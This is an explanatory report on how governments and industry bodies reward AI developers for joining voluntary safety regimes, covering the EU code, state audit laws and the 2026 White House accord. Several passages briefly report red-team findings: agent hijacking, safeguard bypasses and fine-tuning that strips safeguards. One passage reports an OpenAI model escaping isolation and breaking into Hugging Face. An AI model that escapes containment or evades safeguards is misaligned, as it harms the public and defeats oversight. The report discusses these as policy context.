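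The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It does not yet reward companies for joining a governance regime. If the working groups agreed on common security standards for buyers of advanced chips, the ten countries could become a club like the one Nordhaus proposed for carbon.

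Such a club would have trouble attracting Chinese developers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Unless outsiders believe the members would let them in, a trade restriction mainly encourages them to develop their own chips rather than join.

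### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a more ambitious condition for market access. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their regulators enforced minimum standards on developers. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries.

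International aviation has similar arrangements. The US aviation regulator assesses how well other countries oversee their airlines. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until India regained its rating in April 2015. Each airline therefore had a reason to want better regulation at home, even if its own planes were safe.

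Trager and colleagues' plan also tries to solve a common problem with sanctions: each country would rather leave enforcement to others. Certification could require a country to ban trade with uncertified countries. If it kept buying from one, it would risk losing its access to every other member.

The plan would protect commercial secrets better than international inspections of companies, because developers would deal mainly with their own national regulator. A poorer country without enough specialists could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the regime and admit others later.

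Certifying countries weakens the link between a company's behaviour and its reward. Suppose a country has three developers and one secretly breaks the rules. That developer keeps its foreign customers if the country stays certified, but if the country loses its certificate, the two honest developers lose their foreign customers too. Cambodian factories faced the same problem when their quota bonus depended on the whole industry's behaviour. The national regulator would have to restore the incentive by punishing the company that broke the rules.

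The import ban would also be difficult to apply. Since Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023, AI has spread into so many kinds of work that almost any product might have some in its supply chain. A customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car door, just as they can't tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. The export controls would be easier to enforce because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers.

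### Checks built into chips

Smugglers can still get chips past export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American investigation into a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes argues that when governments restrict AI without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smugglers, foreign suppliers and private machines, where regulators see less of what they do.

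Gomes instead proposes selling chips more widely but building verification into them. Through *attestation*, a chip produces a signed record that lets outsiders confirm which approved software it is running. Such chips could log training runs and limit the computing power available to anyone who refuses to be checked. A buyer would accept monitoring in return for chips it could not otherwise import. This could satisfy the compliance condition better than an ordinary export licence, because the check continues after the sale.

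The proposal is aimed particularly at poorer countries that cannot train their own models and rely on open-weight ones. Gomes thinks restricting those models would not remove the danger of misuse. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and their method also worked on a closed model that customers could retrain through OpenAI's service.

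The chips would not stop every misuse. Someone who has already downloaded a small model can run it on an old computer without attestation, and can retrain it with so little computing power that a limit on large workloads would not apply. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware, large-scale checking and civil liberties remain problems.

Buyers may also distrust chips that report on them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and opposed proposals to add remote "kill switches". If buyers think a foreign government could spy on them or turn off their machines, they will value the chip less and have less reason to accept the bargain. A design that outside experts could inspect might reduce this fear, and so might control by an international body, which Gomes also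 proposes.

### Free testing by government specialists

Governments also offer developers expert testing, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

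In 2025 CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could combine them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on ways round its safeguards against biological misuse.

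A developer might pay several hundred thousand dollars to buy similar work privately, which is what Brundage and colleagues estimated for their most limited audit. The computing alone can cost that much. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing in an inquiry into a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, which was involved in the hack, paid for the processing.

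The most valuable part of the offer is probably classified knowledge, such as information about nuclear weapons, which private testers cannot legally consult. Anthropic worked with the US nuclear weapons agency to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. Without the agency's help, the company would have struggled to learn which questions were dangerous.

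Government testing of this kind helps a developer improve its model but does not give it a certificate to show customers. The testers generally cannot stop a release, and they depend on developers for early access, so a tester that published every embarrassing result might get less access next time. If the government required a test before buying a model, developers would have a stronger reason to cooperate, but some might share less than they would with a confidential adviser.

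Any developer can download Inspect, the British institute's free set of tools for testing models. Inspect spreads good testing methods, but it cannot attract companies to a regime because they can use it without joining.

### Sandboxes and public computing power

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. The EU's AI Act requires every member country to take part in at least one. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment that year extended it. Spain had already selected 12 AI systems for its sandbox in 2025.

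A company in an EU sandbox receives advice on how the law applies to its product. If it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the AI Act during the trial, though it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end it receives a report it can use to help show compliance. Small firms and start-ups have priority and normally take part free of charge. They also pay lower fees for official assessments and face lower maximum fines.

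Evidence from finance suggests that such schemes can help young companies in other ways. Giulio Cornelli and three other economists studied Britain's sandbox for financial technology and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. Because the regulator chose promising applicants, the researchers compared companies in early groups with those in later groups that had yet to start. Investors may have seen the regulator's acceptance as a good sign.

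Frontier developers gain little from the sandboxes, because these mainly suit specific products, such as software for selecting job applicants. But a small company that would otherwise pay €50,000 for legal advice may enter a regulated market only because of this help.

The same difference in scale limits the appeal of public computing power. European start-ups and small firms can apply for free time on the EU's supercomputers, including grants of up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast procedure. At a commercial price of $2 per chip-hour, the largest of these fast grants is worth $100,000. A frontier developer with 100,000 chips uses that much computing in half an hour. The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, mainly serves researchers and teachers.

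Public computing could still help a regime indirectly. A government could give it to independent auditors, who need computing power to test large models and might otherwise accept it from the companies they audit, as METR did. Governments could also make their grants to smaller developers conditional on safety checks. These programmes currently aim mostly to promote research and business, so a company can benefit without joining a safety regime.

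### Legal protection for companies that follow a standard

American states have begun to offer legal relief to companies that follow recognised standards for managing AI risks. The two most common standards are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is free and voluntary, and ISO 42001, an international standard for which outside auditors can issue a certificate. Both describe how an organisation should find, measure and reduce risks. Like ISO 9001, they cover the company's procedures more than the safety of its products.

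Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares how states use these standards.

| Law or bill | What the company does | What it receives | Status when Fryc wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | Follows the NIST framework or a similar one | A defence against penalties | Enacted |
| Colorado's original AI law | Follows NIST, ISO 42001 or a similar standard | A defence against action by the state | A working group proposed removing the references to outside standards |
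| Washington bill | Follows NIST or ISO 42001 | A presumption that it obeys the bill | Proposed |
| Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | Tests its system and gives the state details of its data, risks and test results | Protection from some product-liability lawsuits | Proposed |

The Texas defence is worth little to a frontier developer. The law mainly prohibits deliberate misconduct, such as building an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves, and a developer can avoid that without adopting any framework. Only the state can enforce the law, and the fine for a violation that a company can't correct is at most $200,000. The defence would not protect the company if a family sued over a death. The bills in the last row could be worth much more because they cover private lawsuits.

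Companies may benefit from following a standard even in states with no safe harbour law. Fryc notes that courts have long considered industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care or whether its product was defective. This reduces the value of a law that only lets a company present its certificate as evidence.

### Private regulators and the IVO bills

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a larger reward for developers that choose to join a private regulator and meet a higher standard of care. People harmed when a customer misused such a developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. The government would authorise several of these regulators, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

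Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, promotes a similar scheme in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. Under that scheme, the government sets safety goals, and licensed "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) work out how to measure them and test the companies that volunteer. A company that passes earns a seal of approval, and a state may add protection from lawsuits.

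California's SB 813 initially offered developers strong legal relief, but legislators weakened it before the bill became law. In March 2025, the bill would have given certified developers a complete defence against lawsuits for injuries or property damage. A later version offered only a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could challenge with evidence. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the bill's text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This adds little, since courts could already consider industry standards.

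Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for choosing IVOs, so companies can't yet know what an audit will involve. Developers don't have to use an IVO. The law bars IVOs from accepting payment that depends on their findings, but companies may choose and pay their auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that lenient auditors will win more business under this arrangement.

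The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, it argued that courts might treat a company without an audit as careless, which would make a voluntary audit compulsory in practice (Business Software Alliance, 2026). It wanted the law to rule this out. It also objected that the state might approve auditors with no proven record. That is a serious concern, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

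Virginia and Illinois have taken different approaches, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Because the audits are mandatory, developers covered by the law don't need a reward for agreeing to them. The audits could also create the first steady demand for auditors, which would make voluntary certification cheaper elsewhere.

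### Whether protection from lawsuits makes developers careless

The main objection to legal relief is that a company has less reason to prevent harm if it will not have to pay for it. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose a developer's model has a 3% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $10 million would reduce the chance to 1%. Victims who sue have a 60% chance of winning, or 30% if the developer holds a certificate.

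| Developer's choice | Cost of precaution | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no precaution | 0 | $18m | $18m |
| No certificate, takes the precaution | $10m | $6m | $16m |
| Strict certificate, takes the precaution | $10m | $3m | $13m |
| Lax certificate, no precaution | 0 | $9m | $9m |

Without certificates, the developer takes the precaution because it saves $2 million overall. If the certifier requires the precaution, the developer still takes it and will join for any audit fee below $3 million. If the certifier doesn't require it, the developer joins and drops the precaution, and the expected harm to the public rises from $10 million to $30 million a year. A lax certificate is worth $9 million to a careless company but only $3 million to a careful one, so it would attract the worst applicants, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

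Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to make AI developers careful. Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so courts rarely explain what a developer should have done. When a case reaches trial, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI set the standard, and they may award very different sums for similar harms. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Only about half the money paid in such cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

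Ball also limits the protection to misuse by customers. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the developer could still face a lawsuit. He compares misuse of AI to telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train its model to refuse many dangerous requests, while a phone company can't easily design a telephone that blocks fraudsters' calls. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason developers train their models this way.

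Ball answers that the private regulator would require such safeguards directly, and could do so before anyone was hurt. The proposal therefore depends on how strict the regulators are, and they would be competing for business from the developers they supervise. Ball includes protections against a race to the lowest standard. A legislature could test these protections at less risk by starting with a presumption of reasonable care, as the second version of SB 813 did, because victims could still win by showing that a certified company had been careless.

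## Which AI companies have joined voluntary regimes, and why

Most large AI developers have joined at least one voluntary regime since 2023, although few of the benefits that governments offer them depend on outside safety checks. Some developers joined one regime and refused another, and these choices are the best available evidence of why developers join.

### The White House commitments of 2023

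In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also agreed to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year, including Nvidia, Cohere, IBM and Apple.

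None of the companies received a contract, a subsidy or legal relief for signing. But they did face the threat of regulation, because the administration said in the same announcement that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The order came in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress passed no general AI law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any company that signed to avoid a law did avoid one, though its signing may have had nothing to do with that.

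*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have protected its weights but kept quiet because a detailed account of its defences would help thieves. Outsiders can't tell such a company from a careless one, so both get the same credit for signing. Securing weights is also expensive and hard to observe, and under the compliance condition we should expect companies to neglect such promises first when nobody can penalise them.

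At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a detailed safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, Google maintained that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

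### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU. A company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself how to prove that it complies with the Act.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Their developers must assess severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

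In return, the Commission offered signatories modest legal relief. It would mainly check whether they kept to the code, which it said would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty for them. It would also take their commitments into account when setting fines and, for the first year, treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information.

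More than two dozen companies were on the code's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on it. Elon Musk's xAI objected to the copyright terms as overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the law's transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is the longest and most technical part of the code, so xAI's choice suggests that the company was more worried about limits on training data and disclosure than about safety checks.

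Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Signing could still save a company money even if the code requires more than the Act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extra work costs €10 million a year, while staying outside costs €4 million a year in additional legal advice and correspondence. Signing then saves money if it lowers the company's expected fines by more than €6 million a year. For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €4.5 billion, so signing would only have to reduce the annual chance of that fine by about 0.13 percentage points.

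On those numbers, almost any company of that size should sign. Meta may have thought the code would cost it much more, for example by delaying products or restricting the data it could use for training. It may have expected that the Commission would never impose a large fine, or feared that a regulator would use its signature against it. It may also have wanted to oppose European regulation in public.

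The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines, demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Before then, it could not impose the penalty that signatories were protected from. The year of leniency ended at the same time, so signatories now have to do everything they promised. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

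Most of the large signatories joined a year before enforcement began, so the prospect of fines must have been enough to persuade them. Their decisions are little evidence of how appealing voluntary regimes are in general, because the underlying duties would have applied to them even if they had refused.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The United States has no comparable national law for frontier developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review, in which developers can give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

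Officials then began negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines, and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. A developer that knows in advance which foreign customers it may serve can sign contracts with them sooner.

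The order followed months of infighting within the administration and was weaker than an earlier draft, which had a much longer review window. A shorter review makes participation less burdensome for developers but gives testers less time to find problems.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies were also asking for common standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged governments not to adopt conflicting rules. Common rules save money for a company that sells the same model everywhere. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the proposal self-serving but still advises the G7 to accept it, because the standards could be widened to cover how the companies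 behave. Its advice is conditional on government and civil society taking part in the process and on the result being enforceable.

In July Hassabis called for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

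Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

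The model for the plan is FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA charges its members fees, writes rules and punishes violations. It can do this because the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and because a federal agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business. The planned authority would have no legal backing and, so far, no announced power to punish, so a developer could leave it and keep selling.

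Third parties could supply the missing penalty. Brookings gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted and cut off from financial markets. Banks, insurers or government buyers could similarly refuse to deal with developers outside the Standards Authority. That would make membership a condition of market access without a new law, but it would give the authority's founders great power over their competitors.

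### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted it after a conversation with the Speaker of the House, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the companies agreed to it, but Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that neither company signed. AMD's chief executive also attended, but AMD is not among the six signatories.

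The accord fits on one page. As Deutscher (2026) describes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it asks developers for four things:

- internal controls that track a model's dangerous abilities and stop it from launching cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

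The accord originally set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

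These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The minimum standards are internal to each company, so auditors may hold some companies to weaker standards than others. American chemical companies also set their own targets under Responsible Care, and members cut pollution no faster than non-members.

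The accord offers no contracts, market access, compliance resources or legal relief. Its one concession is to encourage the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that many people overlooked the importance of this concession. Competitors that agree on common rules risk a US antitrust lawsuit, because a shared safety standard can also slow down products or exclude rivals. The White House's invitation doesn't give the companies immunity, but it probably makes a federal case less likely while this administration is in office.

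Joining also required little of the companies. Deutscher notes that the six had already adopted several of the practices. Trump announced no way to enforce the accord, though he called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In terms of the first model above, the compliance cost C was small and the penalty F was zero, so even a slight gain in reputation or goodwill would satisfy the participation condition.

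### The threats behind the accord

When the companies signed, OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its models had escaped its isolation from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, and the company faced a class-action lawsuit over the incident. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

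The federal threat was vague. Earlier in September, Trump had said of the AI industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." After the accord he set up the task force, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects to consider whether the government needs new powers over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report dangerous incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Trump opposed new federal legislation and Congress could not agree on any, so companies had little reason to expect a strict national law soon.

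The states posed a more definite threat. In July 2026 Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act follows laws in California and New York but adds a yearly outside audit. All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws' main terms.

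| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois tries to keep auditors independent of the developers they audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on site and forbid it to copy documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's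 old audit system.

The fines are small for a frontier developer. A company with $14 billion in revenue earns $3 million in about two hours. If the only consequence were a first fine of up to $1 million, a company could even save money by skipping an audit that costs $1 million or more. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because a lawsuit from the state's attorney general would alarm customers and investors.

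Illinois's SB 315 made it easier for developers to accept the accord's audit commitment. A developer that must pay for a yearly audit from 2028 gives up little by hiring an auditor a year earlier, and it gets time to practise. However, the accord's audit checks whether a company's safety controls work, while the Illinois audit checks whether the company obeys the Act.

Illinois also gave companies a reason to want a federal scheme. A developer can satisfy the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state agency decides that its standards are substantially equivalent. The accord requires too little to qualify, since it contains no duty to report incidents or publish audit results. But if federal officials turned it into detailed guidance, membership could replace a state's requirements, giving companies real legal relief. For now, the law firm Crowell & Moring's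 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as, in effect, a national framework.

### What the companies say they want

Companies also explain their preferences in policy papers. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main statements of five developers.

| Company | Checks before a model's release | Outside audits |
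|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a dangerous release | Detailed rules for independence, including random assignment of assessors |
| OpenAI | CAISI would become the government's main testing body; no position on whether it could block a release | Every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, by established audit firms, at first to check that a company followed its own process |
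| Microsoft (2023 paper) | A new regulator would license powerful models and the data centres that train them | Part of licensing, with no separate audit system |
| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models and technical staff with the government | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's position is the strictest and would expose it to the greatest loss, because the agency could stop it from selling a finished model. Random assignment is also one of the reforms that reduced false reports in Gujarat. Anthropic's position may suit it commercially, because it sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to pay for a product that has passed a demanding test. A strict agency would also bind Anthropic's less cautious rivals.

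Google's plan would cost developers less. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own process may have to pass one with a poor process, and established audit firms may know little about AI. The plan would also limit the government's power to block a release, so developers could plan launches with more confidence.

Meta's main concern is speed. Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. His essay does not mention external audits, but the accord he drafted includes one. That audit can take place after a model's release, with no deadline and no penalty, so it does not conflict with his main objection, which is to delaying releases.

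Microsoft called for licensing in 2023 but did not sign the much weaker accord in 2026. Its decision not to sign is therefore poor evidence that it objects to outside checks. It may have changed its mind since 2023, or it may have seen little point in a pledge that other companies wrote.

Most of the five companies in this comparison ask for predictability, meaning one set of rules, known in advance, that also applies to competitors. OpenAI, for example, treats state laws as a step towards a national standard, and Anthropic would let a federal law replace state laws only if it were at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. None of the positions compared includes a request for better-paid contracts or subsidies, but the comparison did not set out to look for such requests, so the companies may have made them elsewhere.

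Policy papers are weak evidence of what a company would accept, because a company can safely support a strict law that it does not expect Congress to pass. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms is stronger evidence of its priorities, because the company lost a contract by refusing.

### Whether common rules shut out smaller rivals

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, thinks the large American companies have another motive. On 13 September 2026 its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect.

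The economic argument behind this charge is that fixed compliance costs, such as audit fees, burden small developers most. A company can therefore profit from a rule it pays to follow if the rule hurts a rival more.

Suppose a set of standards costs every developer $50 million a year. A smaller rival with sales of $600 million and a profit of $48 million would then lose money, so it closes. Customers who spent $300 million a year with it move to the large developers, which keep half of that as profit. Together, the large developers gain $150 million a year, and how much each one benefits depends on how many of them share it.

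| Large developers that share the customers | Extra profit for each | Cost of the rules for each | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150m | $50m | +$100m |
| 3 | $50m | $50m | 0 |
| 6 | $25m | $50m | −$25m |

A single dominant company would gain a lot from such rules. Three equal companies would only break even, and six would lose money, unless the rules drove out several rivals or deterred new ones. Shutting out one small competitor is therefore too small a gain to explain why three or six fierce rivals would accept costly rules. It explains their support for cheap rules even less, because those would drive nobody out.

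The design of the state laws also counts against the charge. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue need no audit, and a large developer that wanted to crush small rivals would prefer a law without this exemption. For a company just above the threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The three companies behind the Standards Authority also sought federal oversight first, which would have limited their control over the rules. In July 2026, Google joined a public statement supporting open-weight models, which many of the leading companies' smaller competitors publish.

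These points answer the complaint about cost better than the complaint about control. A standard can exclude a rival without costing much. For example, a rule that every developer must be able to switch off a dangerous model would be cheap to follow for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but impossible for one that has published its weights. A developer that can't get an approved auditor would also be unable to comply, and the Standards Authority intends to certify the auditors. Brau and Carraro's theory predicts that members will be tempted to exclude rivals in these ways, since members earn more while some rivals remain outside.

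Cohere has a commercial interest in weak or late rules. But it signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU's code, and public officials, rather than its competitors, ran both processes. Its record therefore fits its claim that it objects to who writes the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests giving banks, health companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups a formal role in any industry body, with the right to take rejected proposals to a government overseer. Smaller developers would also need a vote, or at least a right of appeal to someone who does not compete with them.

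### What so few decisions can show about motives

The membership lists show who was willing to sign what. The table gives the position of ten companies on the main regimes.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | EU code, first list of August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
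| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |

Meta's choices fit the participation condition. It refused a detailed code backed by a regulator and signed a one-page accord without penalties. Because the same company made both choices, its general attitude toward safety pledges can't explain the difference. But Meta also wrote the accord and has a long history of disputes with European regulators, so the code's heavier burden may not have been the deciding factor.

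Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, accepted the stricter code and stayed out of the easier accord, which cost alone can't explain. One possible explanation is that both sell cloud services to European businesses and governments, who may want a supplier with a clear legal position. The code offered that, while the accord offered customers almost nothing they could use. Another possibility is that both companies, which also supply computing power to frontier developers, saw the accord as a matter for those developers.

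Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined every voluntary regime, so their decisions do not help to separate one motive from another. Each faced possible regulation, lawsuits, nervous customers, worried employees and pressure to match its rivals. There are 32 possible combinations of these five pressures, and researchers have only a few regimes to compare. In September 2026 all five were present at once. The companies' decisions also affected each other. Once Zuckerberg and Huang had gathered support, a chief executive who refused would have had to do so at the same table as the president.

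The lists do support the narrower conclusion that developers will sign undemanding promises without any commercial reward, as they did in 2023 and in September 2026. They will also accept a demanding code without a market premium when the law already imposes similar duties and a large market is at stake. No frontier developer has yet had to choose whether to join a voluntary regime with deep audits, real penalties and no law behind it. The fact that six companies signed the accord therefore doesn't show that they would join such a regime without a commercial reward, or how large a reward they would need.
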